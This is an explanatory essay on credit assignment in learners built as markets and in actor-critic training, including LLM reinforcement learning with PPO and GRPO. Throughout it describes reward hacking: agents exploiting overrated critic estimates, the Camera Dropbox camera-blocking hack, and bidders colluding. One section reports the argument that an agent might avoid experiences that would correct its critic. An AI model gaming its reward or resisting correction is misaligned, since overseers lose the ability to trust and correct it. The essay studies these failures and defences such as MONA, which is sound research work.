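The same prices also let unnecessary steps persist. On routes from the left-hand start, the memory sometimes already held the right value, 0. The agents still set it to 1, moved north, and set it back to 0 before going on, taking six actions when four would have been enough. The extra steps survived because the rule for moving north worked only when the memory held 1, and because each extra agent bought and sold at the same price. Only a small tax on computing time favoured the shorter route.

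### A modern economy that creates credit

The training algorithm published in *Economy of Minds* gives each new agent starting wealth without taking it from any existing account. Qi and colleagues' populations of agents still improved on all five of their tasks.

One reason may be that their training procedure takes back some of the unearned credit. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the program deletes it, restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again. This cancels all the payments the bankrupt agent made during that attempt, including those it made with money it didn't have. An agent can therefore profit from a newcomer's starting wealth only if the newcomer survives the task.

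The agents also had little time to find a way to exploit the system. The mathematics population trained on 100 problems and the financial one on 30, whereas Hayek needed a few hundred thousand to learn Blocks World. Hayek also started from random code, so living on created money may have been much easier to discover than solving a problem. The language models, by contrast, could already do parts of the work before training began.

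Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixing each bid at entry worked best. They connect this result with Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can lead to speculative bubbles. In a bubble, an agent might pay 50 for a position that leads to a reward of 13, because it expects to resell the position for 60. Each sale conserves money, and the last buyer takes the loss.

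Changing the economy's settings did much less damage than in Hayek. On mathematics, multiplying the rent by ten lowered average accuracy from 43.9% to 41.8%, and cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%. On financial research, removing the auction lowered the average from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question on a 20-question test.

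## What has been proved about learners built as markets?

Baum argued that a new agent can profit only by bringing in more reward, but this depends on sensible trades at competitive prices, which his Hayek system did not guarantee. Since 2016, several groups have proved more precise results. Some theorems give conditions under which agents do best by bidding honestly. Others show how a budget limits how long an agent can promise more than it delivers.

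### An auction that makes honesty pay

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that each perform one fixed action and learn only what to bid. Let $Q^*(s,i)$ be the discounted reward the learner can expect if agent $i$ acts in state $s$ and the best agents act from then on. If every agent bid its $Q^*$, the highest bidder would always be the best agent to act. The designer therefore needs payments that make this bid each agent's best choice.

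They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding the true value is therefore best, whatever rivals bid. Suppose a position is worth 10 to an agent whose only rival bids 8. Any bid above 8 wins the position for 8, so exaggerating gains nothing, and a bid of 7 would give up a profit of 2. If the rival had bid 11, an exaggerated bid of 12 would win at a loss of 1.

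The winner then sells the position it creates. If agent $i$ wins in state $s$, earns $r$ and moves the learner to $s'$, its profit is

$$U_i(s) = r + \gamma \max_k b_k(s') - \max_{j \neq i} b_j(s),$$

where $b_k(s')$ is agent $k$'s bid in the next state. Chang and colleagues proved that when every agent bids its $Q^*$, none can gain by changing its own bid alone, which makes honest bidding a Nash equilibrium. For tasks with a fixed number of steps they proved more, by working backwards. At the last step a position is worth only its reward, so honest bidding is best there. Agents one step earlier then know what they can sell for, and the same reasoning applies to them.

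A market can also settle on a worse outcome. Suppose a position is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, they bid 100 and 0, and the winner pays the other's bid. The first agent wins and pays nothing. The position is worth more to the second agent, but it would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

### Bids of 10 and 8

The profit formula doesn't conserve credit. The previous owner receives the highest bid, but the winner pays the second-highest. Chang and colleagues compared this rule with two that do conserve credit. Leaving discounting aside, bids of 10 and 8 lead to these payments:

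| Payment rule | Winner pays | Previous owner receives | New credit | Is honest bidding best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, as in the bucket brigade | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Vickrey | 8 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 8 | 8 | 0 | Yes |

In a first-price auction, an agent that values a position at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, so if its best rival bids 8, it will try to win with a bid just above 8. The credit-conserving Vickrey auction removes this incentive to underbid, but it pays the previous owner only 8 for a position worth 10. Earlier agents then bid honestly, but based on an income that is too low. If the best rival's value is always 80% of the winner's, a value of 10 at the end of a chain shrinks to 8 one sale earlier and to 3.3 after five sales. Under the plain Vickrey rule the value stays at 10, but the five sales create 10 units of new credit.

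Duplicating agents removes the difference between what the winner pays and what the previous owner receives. If a second agent has the same action as the first, the honest bids are 10, 10 and 8, so the winner pays 10 and the previous owner receives 10 under all three rules. Chang and colleagues proved that with at least two copies of every agent, honest bidding is still an equilibrium, and at that equilibrium the Vickrey auction conserves credit.

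### What the payment rules did in practice

In the experiments, each agent's bid came from a small neural network trained to increase the agent's profit. The most informative test had six positions in a row and two actions, move left and move right. The learner received a reward of 0.8 for reaching the right-hand end within 20 steps.

| Payment rule | One agent per action | Two copies of each agent |
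|---|---|---|
| First-price | Bids fall close to zero | Bids spread the reward back along the row |
| Vickrey | Left outbids right | Left outbids right |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Bids fall close to zero | Bids come closest to the true values |

The two Vickrey rules differ only in what the seller receives, so comparing them isolates the effect of credit creation far better than the accidental bugs in Hayek did. When sales created credit, the agent that moved left gained influence even though moving left only delayed the reward, which is internal reward hacking. Conserving credit prevented this, but the conserving markets also failed without duplicate agents, because almost no credit reached the early steps. Markets with both duplicate agents and the credit-conserving rule learned fastest. The test used a very small problem and five runs of each version.

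Duplicating the networks didn't make the plain Vickrey rule conserve credit, because their bids were partly random. If two copies each bid uniformly at random between 9 and 11, the higher bid averages 10.33 and the lower 9.67. Each sale then creates about 0.67 of new credit on average, even though the copies are identical. The theorem's conservation result applies only when the bids are exactly equal.

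Chang and colleagues also tested the credit-conserving rule with duplicates on two larger tasks. In one, agents chose rotations and shifts to make a distorted handwritten digit readable again, and a classifier then identified about 93% of the digits correctly. In the other, a learner had to cross two rooms using skills it already had. When the rewarded goal changed, the market adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. Neither test compared payment rules, so they provide little evidence about the effect of conservation.

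### Buyers without rivals

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out that exact copies also eliminate profit, because every winner pays exactly what the position is worth to it. Companies that own agents would therefore have no reason to join such a market or to copy their own agents. Agents inside a single learner can't refuse to take part, but if the learner breeds from its richest agents, zero profit would make an essential agent look no better than a useless one.

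The problem is worse when a buyer has no rivals. Gemp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, simulated translators who pass a text from language to language. Each translator pays a running cost, and a finished translation earns $1. Translating from French to English costs $0.02 through Spanish and $0.50 directly. With only one translator for each pair of languages, some buyers had no rivals and could pay almost nothing. Under the plain Vickrey rule, the market's operator had to add $0.88 to one sale. Under the two conserving rules, the seller received almost nothing, couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. Its exit left other buyers without rivals, and the collapse spread backwards through the network.

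The lone buyer was keeping credit that earlier translators had earned, and conservation did not prevent this credit diversion. The cheap route returned when each pair was given a second translator with slightly different costs, though two of the four bidding methods still did poorly in first-price auctions. With four translators per pair, all four methods worked.

Gemp and colleagues preferred first-price auctions, which conserve credit and pass more of it back than the credit-conserving Vickrey rule. The price is dishonest bidding. An agent worth 10 might bid 7 in the hope of a profit and lose to an agent worth 8 that bids 7.50. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study how much this can cost. Earlier researchers had shown that at any equilibrium the winner's average value is at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best available.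 If the second-best agent is always worth at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the average best value, the guarantee rises to

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)+\frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

With $\alpha$ at one half, this is 82%. The guarantee weakens quickly when competition is unreliable. If two agents reach 90% of the average best value, but only nine times out of ten, it falls back to about 63%. With four such agents, it is 74%. Trivedi and colleagues found much smaller losses in simulations. But their bounds cover only a single sale, so they don't limit losses that build up along a chain.

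### Language models that bid

Gemp and colleagues then built markets of language-model agents. The models stayed fixed, but each agent had a small network that learned to bid. On questions about news and other documents, different agents could search different collections, and another agent wrote the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need two facts, each searching agent saw only one paragraph.

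| Test | Market of small models | One agent, same small model | One agent, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and documents | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |

On the news questions, the market cost about a tenth as much as the larger model. On HotpotQA, it cost around eight times as much as the single small model, for the same accuracy. Most of that money went to a separate model that scored each agent's relevance to the question, so these markets weren't fully decentralized either. On olympiad mathematics, a market that decided when to check or improve a solution got 74.8% right, compared with 72.6% when a prompted model made those decisions and 69.2% for a single attempt.

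The way agents learned to bid mattered as much as the payment rule. The successful method estimated what a position was worth and bid a fraction of that, raising the fraction after a loss and lowering it after a win. A standard reinforcement learning method scored 40.0% on the news questions, worse than one agent alone. As competition increased, profits fell below their earlier average, so the method treated even winning bids as worse than expected and the agents learned to bid too little.

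Language models can't simply set their own bids, because they are poor judges of their costs and chances of success. *MarketBench* (2026), by Fradkin and Krishnan, treats the ability to judge both as a condition for meaningful bids. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) trains agents to bid for the right to send a message, so that each bid approaches what the message adds to the team's result. A hard limit on spending in each round keeps the agents from communicating too much.

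### Hypotheses that pay for their promises

The agents in Chang and colleagues' auctions had no savings, so overbidding could not bankrupt them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) relies on budgets instead. Its learner faces an endless series of decisions. At time $t$ it picks an option, estimates the option's reward as $e_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It uses many hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward $h_t$.

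Their standard of rationality has two parts. In the long run, the learner must not overestimate its rewards on average:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

It must also have good reason to turn down a better offer. If a hypothesis promises more than $e_t$ infinitely often, the learner must have followed its advice on some set of occasions $M$ and found that

$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\to-\infty$$

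as $T$ runs through the times when the learner turns it down. The hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by an amount that grows without limit.

An auction can meet this standard. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward, and the learner uses the winning bid as its estimate. Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 3 always promises 0.9 and delivers 0.3. It loses 0.6 on each of its first four wins, which leaves it with 0.6. On its next win it bids all 0.6 and gets back 0.3, so from then on it can't bid more than it delivers.

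New hypotheses need some wealth to start with, so the auction gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round. A suitable allowance for hypothesis $i$ at time $t$ is $1/(t\,i^2)$. It adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so every hypothesis eventually gets another chance, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero. Since wealth can never go below zero, the ledger gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le\text{all allowances paid up to time }T.$$

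With this allowance, the learner overestimates by at most 12.3 in total over 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 a round. Over a million rounds, the average is at most 0.00002 a round. The allowances are new credit that no outside reward backs, so this economy doesn't strictly conserve credit. The proof works because the new credit grows much more slowly than the number of decisions. A designer can therefore give newcomers some unearned credit without losing the protection, as long as the amount per decision becomes negligible.

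Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if some option always gives at least a certain reward, and a fast program can identify both the option and that amount, the learner's average reward eventually reaches at least that level. The guarantees apply only in the limit and don't account for how a choice affects later decisions. The learner also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the learner's next choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the learner would never test it.

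In this auction the winner collects the outside reward directly and pays no earlier agent. Qi and colleagues prove a related result for chains of sales. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any agent acting in state $s$ can expect from reward and resale together, and $b(s)$ the highest bid among agents that keep winning there and never go broke. If a newcomer outbids its rivals by at most $\varepsilon$, then

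$$V^*(s)-\varepsilon\le b(s)\le V^*(s).$$

Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and newcomers replace those that bid too little. The proof assumes that almost ideal newcomers keep arriving when bids are too low, and that an agent's expected income in a state doesn't change. But that income includes the next agent's bid, which changes whenever the population does. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that fail, and their starting wealth could still support a useless seller, as in Holland's scheme.

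### Traders with limited losses

Budgets play a similar part in logical induction, a theory of how a learner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The learner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 40% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires that no fast trading program can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. A program counts as fast if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

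*Logical Induction* (2016), the full account by the same researchers, makes this exact. Let $V_n(w)$ be a trader's net worth after day $n$ if $w$ is the true assignment of true and false to all statements, where $w$ must fit everything proved by that day. The trader exploits the market if

$$\inf_{n,w}V_n(w)>-\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sup_{n,w}V_n(w)=\infty.$$

A market is a logical inductor if no fast trader exploits it. Suppose a market kept pricing an endless series of true statements at 40 cents, and a fast program could recognise them. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of 60 cents and repeat, never risking more than 40 cents. A logical inductor must therefore eventually raise its prices for such statements.

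Without the limit on losses, the requirement would be impossible to meet, because a trader that could borrow forever could appear to beat even perfectly fair prices. For example, it could bet $1 on a fair coin flip, double its stake after each loss, and come out $1 ahead at its first win. Ten losses in a row would cost it $1,023, and there is no limit to how long a losing run can last.

### Owners that pay themselves

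As in Hayek, an owner that outbids everyone keeps control at no cost, because it pays itself. An owner that cares about profit would still sell to a rival that offers more than the position is worth to the owner. But the agents in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market are fixed programs that may never sell. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose charging the winner a small share of its wealth at each step, as rent, to dislodge such owners.

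Suppose an owner with 100 units of wealth does nothing useful and always bids everything it has, while a rival bids 30. With a rent of 1% per step, the owner's wealth falls below 30 after 120 steps, and the rival takes over. An owner with 10,000 units would last about 580 steps. Useful agents also pay the rent.

Rent doesn't help when the owner earns something. In another of Chang and colleagues' tests, agent A can move the learner from state Y to state X for a reward of 0.5, and agent B can move it back for another 0.5. B can also act in Y, which keeps the learner there and earns 0.3. The learner does better going back and forth, which earns 0.5 a step. But A is B's only rival in X, and it bids nothing there because its action leads to permanent losses. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, A then receives nothing for bringing the learner to X, so acting in Y is worth only 0.5 to A.

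Acting in Y is worth about 0.8 to B, which is the reward of 0.3 plus the 0.5 that B will pay itself for Y at the next step. B therefore wins every time, and the learner stays in Y. Charging B a rent of 1% would not solve this problem, because its wealth would settle at around 30, far more than it needs to keep bidding 0.8. Adding a second copy of B does solve it, because the first copy must then pay A the full value of X.

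### Collusion and monopoly

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains that one agent can make by itself. Suppose two agents would bid 10 and 8 under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule. They could agree that the lower bidder will bid 0 instead. The winner then pays 0 rather than 8, the previous owner loses 8, and the two bidders can share the savings. Copies do not prevent this if they join the agreement.

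Worse, the plain Vickrey rule lets a buyer and the previous owner create credit if they are partners. Suppose the buyer bids 1,000 and its rival bids 8. The buyer pays 8 and its partner receives 1,000, which creates 992 units of credit. Under either conserving rule, the payment between partners cancels out, as it did in Hayek, so they create no credit between themselves. Bidders can still underpay a third agent.

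Agents don't need to plan ahead to collude. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their learners can settle on cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each would gain by betraying the other, even though each considers only the current round. Bidders of this kind could settle on low bids in the same way. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

A little evidence on monopoly comes from one short test by Qi and colleagues. They added an agent with access to every tool to their financial research market, where each of the other agents could use only one. The generalist briefly multiplied, then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had become broad and unfocused, while the specialists' had become more precise. However, the generalist wasn't trying to keep other agents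 out.

Selling control of the whole situation as one item makes monopoly easier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the situation into separate goods, so that many agents can own and change different parts at once. Setting all the prices together can be too hard to compute, and it isn't obvious how to divide a world that the agents only partly observe. They haven't tested the design, and they say the most pressing need is for precise theorems about such markets.

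### Prices that change the answer

A share that pays $1 if its own price today is below 50 cents, and nothing otherwise, has no correct price. At 49 cents everyone should buy it, and at 50 cents everyone should sell. For a series of such shares, *Logical Induction* proves that the price approaches 50 cents, getting so close that no fast trader can profit reliably from knowing which side of 50 cents it is on.

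Decisions can have the same structure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a learner that chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a second option that pays 1 if the learner's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A learner that could perfectly predict the value of both options would contradict itself, because it would always prefer the option it had predicted it wouldn't take. In their auction, a hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 1 wins, pays up to 1 and receives nothing. Its losses soon limit what it can bid, and the learner comes to take the certain 0.5 almost every time. No hypothesis can collect the 1 that the second option would pay each time the learner turns it down.

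## Do these lessons carry over to agents with learned critics?

Most reinforcement learners today don't use auctions. They have an actor, which chooses actions, and many also have a critic, a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come from each state. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, much as prices guide an economy. If an estimate is too high, the actor can gain credit by reaching the overrated state, even though the learner earns no more reward.

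### Prices that nobody pays

A critic learns from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive error means the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises its estimate for the current state, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action.

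This update uses the next state's value without reducing it. Suppose the critic values one state at 5 and the next at 20, with no reward or discount between them, and each update closes a tenth of the gap. After 22 updates, the first estimate is about 18.5 and the second is still 20. Such repetition is common because many learners store old steps and train on them again. In the bucket brigade, a rule that started with a bid of 20 and bought its position 22 times without income would then bid about 2.

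Copying a value makes sense if the value is a forecast, since any number of states can rely on the same forecast without using it up. But errors are copied too. If the second estimate is 10 too high, every state that leads there will eventually look up to 10 better than it is, and no account shrinks in a way that would reveal the mistake. XCS has the same weakness, because its rules learn from one another's predictions.

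### Errors that cancel over a whole episode

Something like a ledger reappears when we add up the errors of a complete episode. Leave out discounting, and suppose the episode ends after $T$ steps, so that the value of the final state is zero. The estimates in the middle then cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V(s_0).$$

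The temporal-difference errors sum to the reward received minus the critic's first estimate, regardless of its later estimates. With discounting, the same holds if we weight the errors and rewards by $\gamma^t$.

The same accounting applies to the three-rule chain, where the reward comes in and A's bid goes out. The chain's bids are exactly the estimates a critic would learn if it stored a separate number for each state, started them all at 5, and moved each one a tenth of the way to its target in every episode. A simple critic that updates once for each step of every episode therefore conserves credit about as well as the bucket brigade.

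Conservation protects the critic's total but not the individual steps. Suppose an episode has three steps, the estimates are 10, 14 and 6, and a reward of 20 arrives at the end. The table gives the error at each step, first with these estimates and then with the second estimate wrongly set to 50.

| Second estimate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | −8 | 14 | 10 |
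| 50 | 40 | −44 | 14 | 10 |

The mistake diverts 36 units of credit from the second step to the first. An actor trained on these errors will learn to enter the overrated state. This credit diversion should be temporary, because the critic also learns from the error of −44. At a learning rate of 0.1, the next visit lowers the estimate from 50 to 45.6.

Designers can avoid most of the problem by crediting each step with the sum of its own error and all later ones. For the first step, this sum is 20 − 10 = 10 with either estimate. For the second, it falls from 6 to −30, but it falls by the same amount for every action the actor could have taken there, so on average the comparison between actions doesn't change. This method makes each step's credit noisier, because the credit now depends on chance in every later step. Many algorithms therefore give later errors less weight, which reduces the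 noise but lets some of the critic's mistakes affect the credit again.

Critics can also have something like parasites. Suppose a critic adds up a weight for each feature it detects, and a robot always receives a reward of 20 when it holds a box. If a red light is always on at the same time, the box and the light each end up with a weight of 10. The critic will then value a room with only the light on at 10, although the room is worth nothing. After the robot has visited such rooms often enough, the weights move to 20 for the box and 0 for the light. The light loses its share because the critic compares its estimates with what happens next, whereas the redundant sender in the bucket brigade kept its share indefinitely because other rules went on paying for its message.

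### Where the mistakes don't cancel

Training programs often stop an episode before it ends, for example at a time limit, and use the critic's estimate in place of the rewards they didn't wait for. If the program stops after $n$ steps, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n) - V(s_0).$$

The last estimate now counts in full. If the program stops the three-step episode after the first step, with the second estimate at 50, the learner has a total of 40 though it has earned nothing. If training resumes from the same state with the same critic, the next stretch begins by subtracting the 50, which cancels it out. If the program resets the learner to the start instead, the subtraction never happens. The estimate may also never improve, since the learner hasn't seen what follows that state. A learner that is regularly cut off could therefore gain credit by being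 in an overrated state when time runs out.

Some actors don't use the errors at all. For continuous actions, such as how much force a motor should apply, a common method trains the actor to choose the action the critic values most. Nothing is subtracted from that value, so the actor gains from every overestimate it can reach. Suppose a walking robot has tried speeds up to 4, and its critic has correctly learned that each unit of speed is worth 2. The critic may then value a speed of 10 at 20, although at that speed the robot would fall over and earn nothing. Training pushes the actor towards higher speeds until falls start to appear in the data.

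This is internal reward hacking, and no other part of the learner pays for the actor's gain.

### Ten worthless actions

Overestimates appear even when the critic is right on average. Q-learning values a state by its highest estimate, which usually contains a lucky error. Suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that all ten errors are below $x$ is $((1+x)/2)^{10}$, which gives an expected maximum of

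$$\frac{10-1}{10+1} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.82.$$

The learner then uses this 0.82 to update the states before it. If every state is like this one, and fresh errors appear in each round of updates, the average bias $b$ changes from one round to the next by the rule

$$b_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,(b_{\text{old}} + 0.82).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bias is 0.74 after one round, 4.8 after ten, and eventually 7.4, even though the environment has never given any reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would reach 81. In Hayek, an agent that kept paying 7.4 for a worthless position would go broke, but a critic has no account to run down.

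*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this systematic overestimation as a main cause of failures when people combined reinforcement learning with neural networks. The paper derived conditions under which overestimation should make Q-learning fail, and supported them with experiments. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed an early fix that keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it. Since the second set's errors don't affect which action is picked, the ten worthless actions would be valued at 0 on average.

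The double estimator can underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and another 0, with the same errors as before. The action with the highest estimate in the first set is the wrong one 28% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.36 instead of 0.5. Taking the highest estimate from a single set would give 0.64 on average.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that overestimation also occurs in systems with a separate actor, where it had received less attention, and that the errors accumulate. The paper introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their values for the next state. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds noise to the actions used in the updates, so that a narrow spike in a critic's estimates has less effect. The table applies each rule to the ten worthless actions,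 assuming that the two critics' errors are independent.

| How the learner values the next state | Average error in one round | Settled bias, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of one critic's estimates | +0.82 | +7.4 |
| One critic picks the action, the other values it | 0 | 0 |
| One critic picks, and the lower of the two values counts | −0.015 | −0.14 |
| Lower of two values, for an action chosen at random | −0.33 | −3.0 |

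The last row shows that when the actor isn't exploiting either critic, taking the lower value makes everything look worse than it is. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several researchers have found this underestimation in experiments. The protection depends on the critics making different mistakes. Two critics that learn from the same data may overrate the same action, and if their errors were identical, the bias would return to 7.4.

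Another remedy limits how quickly the actor can change. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) derives an upper bound on the critic's error and finds that keeping each new policy close to the last one reduces that error. The walking robot would then move from a speed of 4 to perhaps 4.2, and the critic would train on the results before the actor changed again.

These methods all have equivalents in bookkeeping. Double Q-learning chooses an action with one estimate and values it with another, much as a firm might have someone other than the buyer appraise a purchase. TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, as a cautious accountant would. The limit on policy changes resembles a cap on how much a firm may invest in something it has never sold. These methods make the estimates more reliable, but none of them requires that raising one estimate lower another. This suggests that a critic can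 do without strict conservation if its estimates are checked against real rewards often enough.

### Language models with and without critics

Companies train language models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers did this with and without critics. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older method, normally uses a critic. The critic is often a second language model, and it estimates the reward that an unfinished response will get.

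GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses no critic. As in training on votes, it samples several answers to the same problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. It then usually divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning model.

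GRPO has no critic, so the model can't exploit a critic's mistakes. But GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit, so a pointless paragraph in a correct answer gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. If the paragraph is just as common in wrong answers, its gains and losses cancel over many problems. Until they do, it gets credit for work done by other parts of the answer, much like agent D, which was merely active when the reward arrived.

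A good critic would distinguish the useful paragraph from the pointless one, but measurements suggest that ordinary PPO critics often don't. *SPPO* (2026) plots a critic's estimates for correct and incorrect answers to ten randomly chosen problems. The two sets of curves typically overlap until the last few tokens. By then the answer is almost complete, so the critic's estimates add little information beyond the final reward.

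*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares a critic's estimates with a more direct measure, the share of correct results when the model completes the same unfinished answer many times. This success rate can change sharply within one answer while the critic's estimates stay nearly flat. The pattern appeared throughout a training run of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, in both right and wrong answers. A revised method that made the critic more responsive also improved the model's results at two model sizes.

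A flat critic misplaces credit but doesn't create any. Suppose a decisive step raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, and the answer is correct and earns a reward of 1. The decisive step should get 0.5 and the rest of the answer 0.1. A critic that stays at 0.4 throughout gives the decisive step nothing and the last token 0.6. If the trainer instead credits each step with the sum of all later errors, every step gets 0.6, which is close to what GRPO does without having to train a critic.

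A critic can also get the direction of a change wrong. *TPPO* (2026) shows examples in which the critic's estimate falls after a step that raises the success rate, or rises after a step that lowers it. PPO would then discourage the good step and encourage the bad one. The paper's remedy is a critic that estimates how much each step changes the odds of success and adds up the changes. For example, if the odds start at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance of success) and a step triples them, they become 3 to 4 (about 43%). Each step gets its own estimate, and the estimates together have to account for the final result.

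The critic's initial weights also matter. Trainers often copy them from a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that on problems requiring long reasoning, this standard recipe makes the model's answers much shorter and less accurate from early in training. The paper links the collapse to biased value estimates. A network trained to score finished responses may be poor at judging whether a partial response is going well.

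These are failures of credit assignment that slow learning or push it in the wrong direction. They are weaker evidence of hacking, because a critic that barely responds to anything produces few high estimates for the model to exploit. A more sensitive critic would pass credit back more accurately, but it would also give the model more to exploit wherever its estimates were wrong.

### Would a policy look for its critic's mistakes?

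Each training update pushed the walking robot's behaviour towards its critic's mistake, without the robot searching for one. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a more capable agent would search for such mistakes.

One reason to expect this is that an agent that carries out whichever plan its critic rates highest is selecting for the critic's errors as well as for quality, as with the ten worthless actions. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but rated 100, and no good plan is rated above 10. An agent that compares ten plans will choose a worthless one about once in 100,000 decisions, while one that compares a million will do so 63% of the time. Making the agent better at searching therefore makes the problem worse, unless the critic improves just as fast.

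Against this, some researchers argue that training with a critic doesn't give an agent the goal of getting high ratings. The critic reinforces whatever thinking led to good results, so an agent rewarded for making money may come to plan for making money. The idea of studying its critic for loopholes wouldn't help it do that, and the critic would rate the idea poorly. Similarly, people can compare three or four plans and pick the one that seems best, without searching for the plan that would most impress them. A sceptic can reply that the agent doesn't need to search, because an actor trained directly on the critic's output absorbs information about the critic's mistakes, as the robot did.

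In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes considers an agent in which one part proposes plans and a learned critic judges them, so the agent pursues whatever the critic rates highly. Byrnes calls the agent inner-aligned if the critic's rating of a plan matches the reward the plan would bring. Byrnes expects severe problems by default, including bad credit assignment and agents that manipulate their own training. For example, an agent might avoid experiences that would correct its critic, because the correction would be a loss by its present values. Byrnes doesn't extend this directly to today's language models, whose abilities come mostly from imitating text.

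*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, rates a system's ability to exploit a learned reward model as medium and its incentive to do so as high. It rates the incentive as low for systems that only imitate. These ratings are subjective. They also concern outer reward hacking, because a reward model supplies the outside reward. But a critic trained on that reward will learn to value the exploit too.

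The disagreement matters most for agents that plan by searching against their critic while they work. During training, an actor can end up exploiting a critic whether or not it aims to. The damage then depends on how often real results correct the critic and how much the actor can change between corrections.

### Teaching the first step of a hack

A critic that matched the reward perfectly would leave nothing internal to exploit, but it would also reproduce every fault in the reward. For example, in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can collect the reward for a box twice.

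Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and earns 0.90. The hack takes 6 steps to block the camera and 14 more to score twice, and earns 1.80. Blocking the camera brings in no reward and costs 0.06. But once the camera is blocked, the position is worth 1.86, so a critic that had expected 0.90 registers a total error of

$$-0.06 + 1.86 - 0.90 = +0.90$$

over those six steps. The critic is right. Blocking the camera really did raise the outside reward by 0.90, so the steps that did it have earned their credit. A market that conserved credit would reward them too.

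Better credit assignment makes this worse. The bucket brigade might need dozens of episodes to pass credit back to the first rule in a long chain, but an accurate critic can credit the first step of a hack almost as soon as the learner discovers the rest. Removing the critic doesn't help, because GRPO, which has none, gives the first step of a successful hack the same credit as the last.

### MONA: stopping credit from flowing back

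Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block the backward flow altogether. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It trains each step only on its own immediate reward $r^I$ and on an overseer's approval $r^A$, which is a judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later:

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big].$$

Ordinary training uses the expected future reward in place of $r^A$. Under MONA, a step gets credit for the overseer's approval but not for rewards that come later. The overseer can therefore discourage a hack without recognising it, as long as it sees no good reason to approve of the step that prepares for it.

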